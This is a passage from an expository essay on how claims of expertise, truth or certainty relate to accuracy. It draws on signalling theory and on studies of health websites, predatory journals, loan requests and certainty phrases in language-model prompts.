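Farrell and Rabin then change Sally's preferences so that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better and her performance would be hard to monitor. She now says that her ability is high whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Rayco gives her the undemanding job, which is the better bet when it knows nothing about her. An able Sally then loses the job that suits her, because a less able Sally would make any claim an able one could make.

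Between these extremes, a speaker may want to exaggerate only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then reveals only a range that contains the truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sally's ability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and that she wants Rayco to think it is 10 points higher than it is. An exact figure from her would be useless to Rayco, because she would add whatever she expected Rayco to subtract.

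But she can truthfully say whether her ability is above or below 30. Rayco then estimates it at the middle of that range, 65 or 15. If her ability is 25, she would like Rayco to believe it is 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she names the lower range. If it is 40, she would like Rayco to believe it is 50, which is closer to 65, so she names the higher range. The boundary is at 30 because at that ability she would like Rayco to believe 40, halfway between 15 and 65. The boundary would be lower if she wanted to exaggerate by more than 10 points. At 25 points it would reach zero, and Rayco could not believe anything she said about her ability.

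The same claim of reliability is likely to be more informative in notes between colleagues than on sales pages, because colleagues have less to gain from a reader's false belief. A nurse who tells the colleague taking over from her that she is sure about a dose gains nothing if she is wrong and the colleague believes her. A company selling ear drops gains if readers think a leading expert wrote its page, whether or not one did.

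This theory alone brings the likelihood ratio down to 1 but not below it, because honest and dishonest writers end up making the same claim equally often. A ratio below 1 requires another mechanism, such as the mixture of genres or the collider. Real writers may also be more honest than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests.

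Readers' tendency to believe too much also explains why empty claims survive, since there would be little point in making them if everyone ignored them. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, followed 1,124 eBay auctions of baseball cards over seven months in 2001. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which professional graders score from 1 to 10. About a third of the cards were ungraded, so buyers had only the seller's word. Other things being equal, ungraded cards sold for about 33% more when the seller claimed a 9, and 51% more when the seller claimed a 10, than when the seller claimed a lower grade. When Jin and Kato bought ungraded cards and had them graded, those from sellers who claimed the highest grades were no better on average.

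A careful buyer might have guessed this from the prices. In May 2001, one popular card sold for an average of $1,450 with a professional grade of 10, and for about $94 when it was ungraded and the seller claimed it was a 10. Professional grading cost at most $20, so a seller who really had a perfect card would have been foolish not to pay for grading. When proof is easy to get, a claim made without it can be evidence against the thing claimed.

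### Experts who leave the claim out

A likelihood ratio can also fall because the best writers don't make the claim. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) explains why they might not, using the example of a job interview. Applicants of high and medium ability have good school grades, which they can mention, and those of low ability have poor ones. The interviewer will also receive a recommendation from a former boss, which will be good for high-ability applicants, bad for low-ability ones, and equally likely to be good or bad for medium-ability ones.

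Suppose that employees of low, medium and high ability are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, that there are as many low-ability applicants as high-ability ones, and that the interviewer believes only medium-ability applicants mention their grades. A medium-ability applicant does better by mentioning them, which brings 700, than by keeping quiet, which brings 900 after a good recommendation and 400 after a bad one, an average of 650. A high-ability applicant can count on a good recommendation, so keeping quiet brings 900 and mentioning grades only 700. Low-ability applicants also keep quiet, as long as the risk of being caught in a lie costs them at least 300. Everyone then behaves as the interviewer expects. Feltovich and colleagues call the silence of the best applicants countersignalling.

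In this example, mentioning good grades proves that an applicant is neither one of the worst nor one of the best. The claim is therefore perfect evidence that a writer is reliable if "reliable" means at least medium ability, and perfect evidence against it if "reliable" means high ability.

Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people behave like this in a game with students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each session had four high-skill, eight medium-skill and four low-skill players, and the players redrew their skill levels each round. Each player chose a good or bad grade, then received a salary based on the average value of everyone with the same grade and test result. In one version, high-skill players always passed the test and low-skill players always failed. In the other, a coin toss decided the result. High-skill players earned a small bonus for choosing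 a good grade.

In the last round, 7 of 16 high-skill players chose the good grade when the test was informative, compared with 11 of 12 when it was random. The theory predicts that none of the 16 would. Medium-skill and low-skill players also chose good grades less often when the test was informative, so the drop wasn't entirely due to countersignalling. With the informative test, 23 of 32 medium-skill players chose the good grade in the last round, but the gap between them and the high-skill players could easily have been chance (p was about 0.12). A computer set the salaries, so the experiment didn't show whether employers would understand why a high-skill player might not choose the good grade.

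Even so, the last round shows the effect of the threshold. A good grade was strong evidence of at least medium skill but no evidence of high skill. Of the 31 players with a good grade, 30 (97%) had at least medium skill, compared with 75% of all players, and 7 (23%) had high skill, compared with 25% of all players.

Business schools behave in a similar way. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2015) checked whether the websites of 240 American MBA programmes displayed the schools' positions in published rankings. Compared with the top ten schools in *U.S. News & World Report*, those ranked between 26 and 50 were about 66 percentage points more likely to mention a ranking, and those with the lowest ranks, or none, were a little over 30 points more likely. The Princeton Review, which publishes guides for students, also included some schools in an unordered list of good business schools.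 None of the top 50 schools mentioned this list on the pages that Luca and Smith checked, but 30% of the unranked schools did. On those pages, a mention of the list, even if true, was a sign that the school was outside the top 50.

This isn't firm proof of countersignalling, because the top schools may have thought that applicants already knew their rank and that displaying it would bring little benefit. Whichever explanation is right, a model can predict website text from the frequencies alone. Rankings are also public and easy to check, unlike the claim that an author is a leading expert, so these results show when people leave out a true claim, not how often they make a false one.

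A similar habit among writers would lower the likelihood ratio of "written by a leading expert". A famous surgeon's article doesn't need the phrase, because readers recognize the surgeon's name and publication in the journal serves as a recommendation. A little-known writer has more reason to include it.

### Claims that are costly to fake

A reliability claim stays informative if false ones cost more to make than true ones. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to the situation that Crawford and Sobel studied. The cost can come from a penalty if an audit detects the lie, from the effort of faking evidence, or from the dislike many people have of lying. In his model, the cost grows faster as the lie gets bigger. When the cost is very high, people come close to telling the truth. When it is close to zero, most of them make the same greatly exaggerated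 claims, and a listener learns little.

Suppose that, in the thousand documents, reliability and the claim are again unrelated among academic and forum documents, but a regulator fines promotional pages that falsely claim an expert author. Unreliable promotional pages now make the claim 2% of the time instead of 40%, while reliable ones still make it 40% of the time. The number of unreliable documents with the claim falls from 58.6 to 5.4, and the number of reliable ones stays at 32.4. The odds that a document with the claim is reliable are now 6 to 1, so the claim raises the probability of reliability from 63% to 86%, whereas without the fines it lowered it to 36%. In practice, such fines would have to depend on whether the author is an expert, which is easier to establish than whether the page is accurate.

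Between the extremes, Kartik finds that almost everyone exaggerates somewhat, and that listeners expect this and discount what they hear. An expert who describes herself accurately therefore seems worse than she is. Claims at the top of the scale can't be exaggerated further, so speakers of different ability make the same highest claims. "World's leading expert" is about as high as such claims go, so even where writers have reason not to lie, it may distinguish good writers from one another less well than a more modest description does.

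Penalties for lying also do nothing about sincere mistakes, such as those of the overconfident Alice in Jermyn's prompt.

Effort, like punishment, can make a claim informative, as long as the effort is easier for people who have the quality they claim. A cover letter that closely fits a job advertisement used to take time to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the freelance platform Freelancer.com after April 2023, when it gave some of its workers a tool that wrote such letters with one click. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's keyword overlap with the advertisement and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs and are harder to fake.

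Cui and colleagues measured employers' reactions, not workers' ability. Another writing aid, GPT-4, had come out only a month before. They found no change in overall hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

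A corpus with letters from before and after 2023 therefore mixes two periods in which the same careful letter is evidence of different strength. A predictor that averaged over both periods would give too much weight to the recent letters and too little to the older ones, unless the prompt indicated the date.

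## Who claims expertise and truth in human writing, and how accurate they are

The effect of a reliability claim depends on how often accurate and inaccurate writers make it, and the counts in the previous section were invented. Several groups of researchers have made real counts to help patients judge health websites, warn scientists about dishonest journals, or predict which borrowers would repay a loan. Each group defined accuracy differently, so their results can't be combined into a single figure. For fiction, the evidence is a storytelling convention about three centuries old.

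### Credentials and seals on health websites

In the early years of the web, published guidelines advised readers to look for health pages that named an author with medical credentials. Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, tested this advice on 100 pages about treating fever in children at home, which they found through Yahoo, AltaVista and Google. They compared each page with a checklist based on authoritative medical sources, classed it as more or less accurate, and recorded which of the guidelines' recommended signs it displayed.

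Three signs were associated with accuracy: the HONcode logo, a .org web address, and a copyright notice. The Health on the Net Foundation lets websites display the HONcode logo if they follow its code of conduct. Neither naming the author nor listing their medical credentials was associated with accuracy. Advertising and the lack of a recent date, which the guidelines treated as warning signs, were not associated with inaccuracy.

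This is close to a direct test of "written by a leading expert", and it showed no correlation. But 100 pages are too few to rule out a useful effect. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 20 of 50 accurate pages and 12 of 50 inaccurate ones displayed medical credentials. The likelihood ratio would be 1.67, enough to raise the probability that a page is accurate from 50% to 62.5%. Yet a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the correlation would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

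The signs that did track accuracy may be of little use to a language model, because programs that extract text from web pages to build a corpus often discard them. The logo is an image, the domain is part of the address, and the copyright notice usually sits at the foot of the page. These programs are more likely to keep an author's name and qualifications beside the title, so a model's training text may contain mainly the signs that Fallis and Frické found uninformative.

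Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, examined 121 websites on five topics: chronic lung disease, ankle sprains, emergency contraception, heavy periods and female sterilisation. They checked whether each site gave its sources, gave dates and graded its evidence by strength. They scored each site's accuracy by the share of statements from published medical guidelines that it included. Only 28 sites covered more than two thirds of the statements, while 50 covered less than one third. Sites with the three features tended to score higher, but the correlation was only slight to moderate.

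This score measures coverage more than truth. A short, accurate page would score badly, and a long page could still score well if it repeated the guidelines and added false advice. One of the three features, giving a source, also had little chance of separating good sites from bad, because 113 of the 121 sites did so. Even if all eight sites without a source had been among the 50 with the lowest scores, the other sites would have given one only 1.19 times as often as those 50. A claim that almost everybody makes can't have a high likelihood ratio, although its absence may be a strong warning.

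More recent work has the same problem with coverage. *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* (2024) scored sites about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, separately for accuracy and credibility. Wikipedia scored highest for accuracy, with 23 against an average of 14.35, although volunteers who need no credentials write its articles. The average credibility score was 7.45 out of 13, and no site scored 13. But none of the sites contradicted anything on the accuracy checklist, so a low accuracy score meant that a site had left information out.

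### The type of website

The type of website is a better guide to accuracy than the author's credentials. *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (2024) is a systematic review of 29 studies, 21 of which compared types of website. Commercial sites were generally less accurate than non-profit ones. In studies of coeliac disease, kidney stones and osteoporosis, 51% of medical sites had correct information, compared with 13% to 16% of other sites. Websites owned by alternative health practitioners contained inaccuracies in 80% of cases.

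Those practitioners could also call themselves leading experts, and some readers would agree. The distinction between commercial and non-profit sites isn't always clear either. One of the reviewed studies took its commercial pages only from health information companies and medical clinics, and it found no difference between types of site.

Research on COVID-19 websites from the first year of the pandemic found a similar pattern. According to the review *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, government and health-care sources made few inaccurate statements, while independent users made many. News sites were among the worst sources in one study and among the better ones in another. The share of websites with inaccurate statements ranged from under 10% in two studies to 58% in another, so the results evidently depend heavily on which pages are chosen and how accuracy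 is judged.

Forums give a rough idea of the accuracy of people who mostly claim no expertise. In *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, Farrell (2018) collected 205 health questions from two forums for parents over six months. The advice agreed with evidence-based medical sources 54.1% of the time on one forum and 47.2% on the other. Both figures are close to the 51% for medical sites, but they aren't directly comparable because Farrell scored pieces of advice, not whole websites, and the topics differed.

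These results fit the calculation in the previous section, where the kind of document mattered more than the claim. Adding "medically reviewed" to a prompt should therefore help if it makes a hospital's website a more likely source of the text, and hurt if it mainly suggests a supplement shop.

### What journals claim about themselves

Scientific journals vouch for their articles by claiming to use peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before publication. Predatory journals charge authors without providing a proper review. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* (Shamseer, Moher and colleagues, 2017) compared the websites of 93 probably predatory biomedical journals with those of 99 open-access journals and 100 subscription journals presumed to be legitimate.

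The table combines the two groups of legitimate journals. The likelihood ratios come from the published counts, and a ratio above 1 makes it more likely that a journal is legitimate.

| On the journal's website | Suspected predatory | Legitimate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it uses peer review | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| Names an editor-in-chief | 76% | 87% | 1.1 |
| Claims an official impact factor | 23% | 59% | 2.6 |
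| Mentions the Committee on Publication Ethics | 14% | 55% | 4.0 |
| Has a policy on retracting articles | 13% | 56% | 4.4 |
| Asks authors to register their studies | 6% | 59% | 9.2 |
| Promises rapid publication | 41% | 13% | 0.3 |
| Promotes the Index Copernicus Value, a bogus measure of impact | 33% | 2% | 0.05 |

Readers care most about a journal's claim to use peer review, but that claim is worthless as evidence because nearly every journal makes it. An impact factor, which reflects how often other researchers cite a journal's articles, is better evidence but can also mislead. Among journals that claimed one, the median was 2.96 for suspected predatory journals and 1.75 for open-access journals. Detailed policies, such as those on retraction and study registration, were more useful signs because dishonest publishers could copy them but usually didn't. These policies matter to careful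 researchers, while a promise of rapid publication appeals to authors in a hurry.

Naming an editor was also weak evidence until somebody checked the name. Assessors searched online for the editor-in-chief and two other staff members at each journal that named any. They judged the names legitimate at 192 of 195 legitimate journals but at only 24 of 90 suspected predatory ones. They thought the other 66 had used somebody's name without permission. These judgements were subjective, and the assessors often knew which group a journal belonged to.

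Shamseer and colleagues took the suspected journals from Beall's List, which the librarian Jeffrey Beall compiled alone, by his own criteria. They also used some of those criteria to decide what to measure, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect how Beall chose his journals. They did not check the accuracy of any articles. Editors of medical journals warn in *Predatory journals* (Laine, Babski and colleagues, 2025) that such journals spread unvetted and fraudulent health information. This makes a difference in accuracy likely but doesn't show how large it is.

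Spelling or grammar mistakes appeared on 66% of the homepages of suspected predatory journals, compared with 6% for open-access journals and 3% for subscription journals. This difference may already be out of date. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* (2026) warns that poor language and crude websites are no longer reliable signs, since generative AI makes it easy to produce a polished site with convincing policies. Copied policies would also weaken the best evidence in the table.

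Shamseer and colleagues also mention that predatory journals repeatedly email researchers, praising them as experts or opinion leaders. The praise is meant to win customers. Text of this kind can put the word "expert" next to medical vocabulary even when no expert wrote it.

Promotional language has also become more common in legitimate journals. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, searched 112,916 abstracts from 18 journals for 139 adjectives that can overstate the impact of research. Between 1985 and 2020, the share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 67.0% to 92.5%, and the average number per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6. Longer abstracts could explain part of these increases. *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication*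 (2026) cites earlier studies that found a similar rise for "novel", "innovative" and "promising".

These counts don't measure whether the articles are accurate, and most of the adjectives describe importance rather than truth. But as with the cover letters, how much evidence the words provide depends on the date. In 1985, a third of summaries had none of the adjectives, but by 2020 such summaries were unusual.

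### Stories that claim to be true

Fiction writers have claimed to tell the truth since the first English novels. The title page of *Robinson Crusoe* (1719) states that Crusoe wrote the book himself, and in the preface an unnamed editor says he believes it to be "a just history of fact", without any appearance of fiction. Both claims were false, because Daniel Defoe had invented Crusoe and the editor.

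Jonathan Swift mocked the convention seven years later in *Gulliver's Travels*. His fictional publisher vouches for Gulliver's honesty by reporting that his neighbours had a proverb, "as true as if Mr Gulliver had spoken it". Gulliver then describes people six inches tall, and the praise of his honesty is part of the fiction, like Jane's IQ of 9,000 in her story.

Joel and Ethan Coen's film *Fargo* (1996) opens with text claiming that it is a true story, that the events took place in Minnesota in 1987, and that only the names were changed, at the survivors' request. The plot is invented, apart from a few details that resemble real crimes, and the closing credits carry the usual notice that the characters are fictitious. The Coens have explained that audiences accept stranger events if they believe them to be real. A viewer who reads the closing notice can correct the opening claim, but a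 language model that has only the opening text has to predict whether such a notice will follow.

The rules of r/nosleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories, require authors to write their stories as personal experiences and readers to treat every story as true, even when it plainly isn't. Commenters may not point out that a story is impossible, so they respond with advice and concern. Replies on most forums give a reader some help in judging a post, but these replies support the story's claim to be true. A language model trained on the page would learn from a truth claim followed by what looks like agreement from dozens of witnesses.

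The stories are unreliable in the sense defined earlier, though their writers are not lying in the ordinary sense, since most readers know the convention.

Fiction that claims to be true can be convincing only because writers of true accounts make the same claim. Memoirs, witness statements and magazine features are also presented as true, and a few famous examples of fiction can't show which use is more common. Still, there is reason to expect the claim to appear more often with doubtful material. People seldom announce that a recipe or a bus timetable is true. They do so when readers might not believe them, either because the events were extraordinary or because somebody made them up.

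A false claim doesn't always introduce false content, either. The title page of Defoe's *A Journal of the Plague Year* (1722) attributes the book to a citizen who stayed in London throughout the plague of 1665, when Defoe was about five years old. He used official records of deaths and other documents from the time, and much of the narrator's account of the epidemic is accurate. A model that continued the book might give better information about the plague than one that continued a sincere but badly informed letter.

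### People who rate themselves as experts

Some inaccurate claims of expertise are sincere. Psychologists use the term overclaiming for claiming to know things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people to rate their own knowledge of personal finance and then to state how well they knew a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who rated their own financial knowledge more highly claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for how much each person really knew.

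The effect was specific to the subject, so people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology, for example, overclaimed about biology. Warning participants that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming, which suggests that they weren't just trying to impress. In a final experiment, Atir and colleagues raised some people's opinion of their own knowledge of geography, and those people then claimed to be familiar with more places that don't exist. Self-rated expertise therefore seems to be at least a partial cause of overclaiming.

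The 2015 analysis compared people with the same real knowledge, so it doesn't show that people who call themselves experts know less than others. Somebody reading a text doesn't know how much its author knows. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), by the same three psychologists, separated real expertise from self-perceived expertise. Real experts overclaimed less and self-perceived experts overclaimed more. Real knowledge also reduced overclaiming more among people who thought highly of their own expertise.

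A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 70% of people who rate themselves highly are real experts, compared with 20% of everyone else. Real experts claim to recognise 2 out of 10 invented terms if they rate themselves highly and 1 if they don't. Non-experts claim 4 and 2 respectively. People who rate themselves highly then know far more about the real terms than everyone else, but they also claim more invented terms, with an average of 2.6 compared with 1.8.

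People who call themselves experts may therefore answer ordinary questions well but do poorly when asked about something that doesn't exist. Similarly, a text predictor might answer a question about an invented disease worse after "written by a leading expert", even if it answered one about a real disease better. The experiments used questionnaires, though, and people who rate themselves highly on a form may differ from people who advertise their expertise in print. A 2025 paper by the same team, summarised in the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2025), argues that overclaiming also depends on the information around people when they judge their own knowledge.

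### Promises in loan applications

Loan applications allow a stricter test, because the lender eventually finds out whether the borrower repays the loan. For *When Words Sweat* (2019), Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein collected 122,479 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Borrowers could write whatever they liked in an open text box. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests, and 35% of those loans defaulted.

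Netzer and colleagues compare two invented borrowers who need $2,000 to mend a roof. One describes a hard-working family, asks for help, writes "god bless you" and promises to repay. The other explains that the roof is leaking and adds that they pay all their bills on time. The researchers estimate that the first borrower is about eight times as likely to default. Both borrowers claim to be reliable, the first by promising future repayment, which nobody can check, and the second by citing past payments. The texts differ in many other ways, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the promise.

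Among real loan requests, Netzer and colleagues found that "god" was 2.0 times as likely to appear in those that ended in default as in those that ended in repayment, while "reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in those that ended in repayment. If these ratios held for whole requests, "god" would lower the probability of repayment from 65% to about 48%, and "reinvest" would raise it to about 90%. Pleas for help and explanations of past trouble were also more common in requests that ended in default.

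The evidence for the word "promise" itself is weaker. It appears in the invented example but not among the measured ratios that the researchers discuss in their main text. The blog post *Predictors of Default* quotes a list by the writer Seth Stephens-Davidowitz of phrases used in loan applications by the people least likely to repay. The list includes "promise", "will pay" and "God", but gives no ratios.

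Borrowers who wrote "excellent credit" or "never miss" were less likely to default, and lenders were more willing to fund them. Prosper verified each borrower's credit score and displayed a credit grade, so lenders could check a claim of excellent credit against the grade. This is what the theory of costly lies would predict, since a false claim would have been obvious. Lenders did not catch every warning sign, however. Netzer and colleagues found that the word "god" was more strongly linked to default than to rejection by lenders.

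Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan, a model that used only the text of the loan requests would rank them correctly 67% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that used financial and demographic information and 50% for guessing. But much of the information in the text came from choices that borrowers probably didn't notice, such as tenses and pronouns, rather than from their explicit claims. Requests for loans that ended in default contained more words in the future tense and more references to other people.

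The results cover only funded loans, about one request in six, so they could contain the collider described in the previous section. A borrower with an alarming request who still got a loan may have had other strengths, such as a good credit grade, which would make the alarming words look like a weaker warning sign than they are. Repayment also differs from accuracy. Netzer and colleagues do not accuse the defaulting borrowers of lying, and suggest that many may have sincerely expected to repay, so they could have been wrong about themselves, like the overconfident Alice.

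### From separate studies to a whole corpus

None of these studies sampled a corpus used to train a language model. The health researchers mostly took pages from search engines, which favour some pages over others. Shamseer and colleagues took similar numbers of suspected and legitimate journals, regardless of how many of each were on the web, and Netzer's group used a single lending site. Research on certainty phrases in posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange comes closer, since some training corpora include such posts, but a certainty phrase applies to one statement, not a whole document.

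Measuring the link directly would be laborious but not especially complicated. The odds formula can be rearranged so that nobody has to count how often reliable and unreliable documents make the claim:

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid U)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,/\,P(U \mid C)}{P(R)\,/\,P(U)}$$

Researchers would need to judge the reliability of two random samples, one of documents that make the claim and one from the whole corpus. Suppose that 100 of 200 documents with "written by a leading expert" were reliable, compared with 120 of 200 documents in general. The odds of reliability would be 1 and 1.5, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.67. The margin of error would run from about 0.45 to 0.99, so 400 documents would be barely enough to show that documents making the claim were less reliable than documents in general.

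Finding the documents would be easier than checking them, but a search for the exact phrase would also return pages that quote it, such as complaints about misleading advertisements, and would miss other wordings, such as "by a renowned specialist". Copies of the same sales page could fill much of the sample. The researchers would then have to check the facts in each document against a standard suited to its subject, a task that limited Fallis and Frické to one illness and 100 pages. The researchers would also need to repeat the work for each genre to guard against Simpson's paradox.

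## Phrases of certainty and truth in prompts

Researchers can test a phrase by putting it into a prompt and counting how often the model then gives the right answer, which is quicker than checking a corpus document by document. They have done this with certainty markers and requests for honesty, but hardly at all with claims that a whole text is true.

### Fifty phrases before an answer

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested fifty phrases by placing each between a trivia question and its answer. For example, the prompt might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "I think it's" or "Undoubtedly it's", and the model had to supply the next words. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (a collection of real Google searches) and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 questions about capital cities. Every answer was a single word, and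 a response counted as correct if that word appeared within the first ten tokens.

The main model was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. It is a base model, so the results are direct evidence about document selection. Of the fifty phrases, 18 were certainty markers, 31 were hedges, and one was "It's". Across the four sets of questions, davinci was right 47% of the time after a hedge and 40% after a certainty marker. For capital cities the gap was 17 points. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference is probably real, although it comes from only two of the phrases.

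Zhou and colleagues then tested the phrases on five more models with TriviaQA questions. GPT-4, which is instruction-tuned, also did better after hedges, but only by 2.9 points (82.2% against 79.3%).

Much of the difference comes from factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true. "He realizes that Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong because Madrid isn't the capital, whereas "he believes" would be fine. Zhou and colleagues class eleven of the eighteen certainty markers as factive, including "We know it's", "Wikipedia confirms it's" and "It must be", though the last is doubtful. Davinci was right 35% of the time after these phrases and 47% after the others. The figures for GPT-4 were 77% and 82%.

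The middle column of figures below gives results for the other seven certainty markers, calculated from the published averages on the assumption that every phrase counts equally.

| Model | Kind | All 18 certainty markers | The 7 without a factive verb | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | base | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | base | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-3 Curie | base | 31% | 34% | 33% |
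| GPT-3 davinci | base | 39% | 46% | 47% |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction-tuned | 59% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | instruction-tuned | 79% | 83% | 82% |

Without the factive phrases, the gap between certainty markers and hedges almost disappears. The experiment is therefore better evidence that "We realize it's" lowers accuracy than that confident wording in general does. On capital cities, davinci was right only 14% of the time after "We realize it's", while many other phrases led to a perfect score. In ordinary writing, those words are more often followed by something like "a difficult time" than by the name of a city. The phrase may have lowered accuracy by making a city name a less likely continuation, in which case the result has little to do with how reliable confident writers are.

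Evidentials, which indicate where information came from, significantly improved accuracy on three of the four sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues class "Wikipedia says it's" as a hedge, although many readers would take it as a reason for confidence, and they class 17 of their 31 hedges as evidentials too. Some of the apparent advantage of hedges over certainty markers may therefore come from mentioning a source.

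### Compared with no phrase at all

Only one of the fifty phrases gave davinci higher accuracy on TriviaQA than adding no phrase. The model was right 63% of the time when the prompt contained only the question and a label for the answer, and 66% of the time with "Online says it's", a difference well within the margin of error. "I'm certain it's" lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but the cautious phrase about double-checking also lowered it, by 7 points.

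On *Jeopardy!* questions, the plain prompt scored 45% and no phrase matched it. The best phrase, "It must be", scored 39%, though it belongs to the group that did worst on average. Natural Questions was the exception, with seven phrases beating the plain prompt's 27.5%. All seven mention Wikipedia or the internet, and the best, "Wikipedia claims it's", scored 34%.

Some of the loss seems to come from the position of the phrase. "It's" expresses neither confidence nor doubt, yet it scored 38% on *Jeopardy!*, 7 points below the plain prompt, and was at least 7 points behind on TriviaQA too. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty solved examples, some of which included a phrase, so that the model would learn to write such phrases itself. It answered about 63% of 100 TriviaQA questions correctly with the phrase before the answer, and about 80% with the phrase after it,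 as in "Paris. I think". The second score was roughly the same as with no phrase (78%). When the phrase came first, the certainty version did better than the hedging version, at 67% against 59%, the reverse of the main result.

Averaged over all six models and all four sets of questions, six phrases did significantly better than the plain prompt. The six highest-scoring phrases, at 40% to 42% accuracy, all cite Wikipedia or the internet. "I'm not an expert but maybe it's" came eighth, at 38.7%, almost the same accuracy as "I am 100% sure it's", which came ninth, at 38.5%.

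### Who writes "I'm sure" on Stack Exchange

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public corpus that developers use to train language models. GPT-3 was trained on a different collection of text, so the Pile is only a stand-in. They counted certainty markers and hedges in the questions and answers of the Pile's Stack Exchange section. Certainty markers were more common in questions than in answers (280 versus 104 per million words), while hedges were more common in answers (436 versus 222).

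The paper's main text gives "I'm sure" and "It must be" as examples for the first pair of totals, but the full counts show that a different phrase produces the gap.

| Phrase | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| "I'm sure" or "I am sure" | 25 | 20 |
| "It must be" | 8 | 14 |
| "I'm certain" or "I am certain" | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **All certainty markers** | **280** | **104** |
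| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| "It should be" | 34 | 68 |
| "It could be" | 12 | 28 |
| "It might be" | 10 | 34 |
| "Maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **All hedges** | **222** | **436** |

Certainty markers other than "I know" appear about 35 times per million words in both questions and answers. "I know" isn't one of the fifty phrases in the experiment, although "We know it's" is. "I'm certain" is about twice as common in questions, which fits the explanation, but rare in both. "It must be" is more common in answers. Hedges other than "I think" are still about twice as common in answers, so the pattern for hedges is more robust.

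Individual posts support the explanation better than the totals do, because people who write "I'm sure" in a question are often about to say that they don't know something. In a sample of question posts containing the phrase, Zhou and colleagues found 34 in which the writer was admitting ignorance or showing that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In another 22, the writer was listing what already worked to narrow down a fault.

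### Whether the corpus explains the result

These counts compare questions with answers, but the odds formula needs a comparison between reliable and unreliable text. A phrase could be rare in answers and still be more common in the correct ones. The Stack Exchange counts don't show whether answers that begin "I'm certain it's" are right more or less often than answers that begin "Maybe it's". The prompts in the experiment also marked the place for an answer with "A:", which would already have been enough for a good predictor to rule out that it was continuing a question.

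A model often performs worse after wording to which it assigns a low probability, so the certainty markers might have failed because they were unusual. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing how improbable each phrase was for davinci with the model's accuracy on TriviaQA. The correlation was -0.03, practically zero. This rules out rarity as the cause, but the kind of text that tends to follow each phrase could still affect accuracy. For example, "We realize it's" may tend to lead to an apology.

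They also checked whether hedges raised the probability that davinci assigned to the right answer. When the model answered correctly, that probability was slightly lower after hedges than after certainty markers, for example 53% versus 55% on TriviaQA and 42% versus 45% on Natural Questions. Hedges also spread the remaining probability a little more evenly over the other candidates. Zhou and colleagues conclude that hedges don't work by making the model more confident in its answer.

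That conclusion may go too far, because the model answers a different set of questions correctly after a certainty marker than after a hedge. In an invented example, davinci gives the right answer a probability of 60% on an easy question and 20% on a hard one after a certainty marker, and gets only the easy one right. After a hedge, the probabilities are 65% and 35%, and it gets both right. The average probability on correctly answered questions falls from 60% to 50%, even though the hedge raised the probability on both questions. Comparing the probability of the right answer over all questions would avoid this problem.

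Zhou and colleagues also tested seven phrases that state a percentage, such as "I'm 90% sure it's", at levels from 0% to 100% on 50 questions from each question set. Accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90% and fell at 100%. In 21 of the 28 combinations of phrase and question set, the right answer had a lower probability at 100% than at 90%. The stated percentage also predicted accuracy poorly. On TriviaQA, "I'm 90% sure it's" led to a correct answer only 57% of the time.

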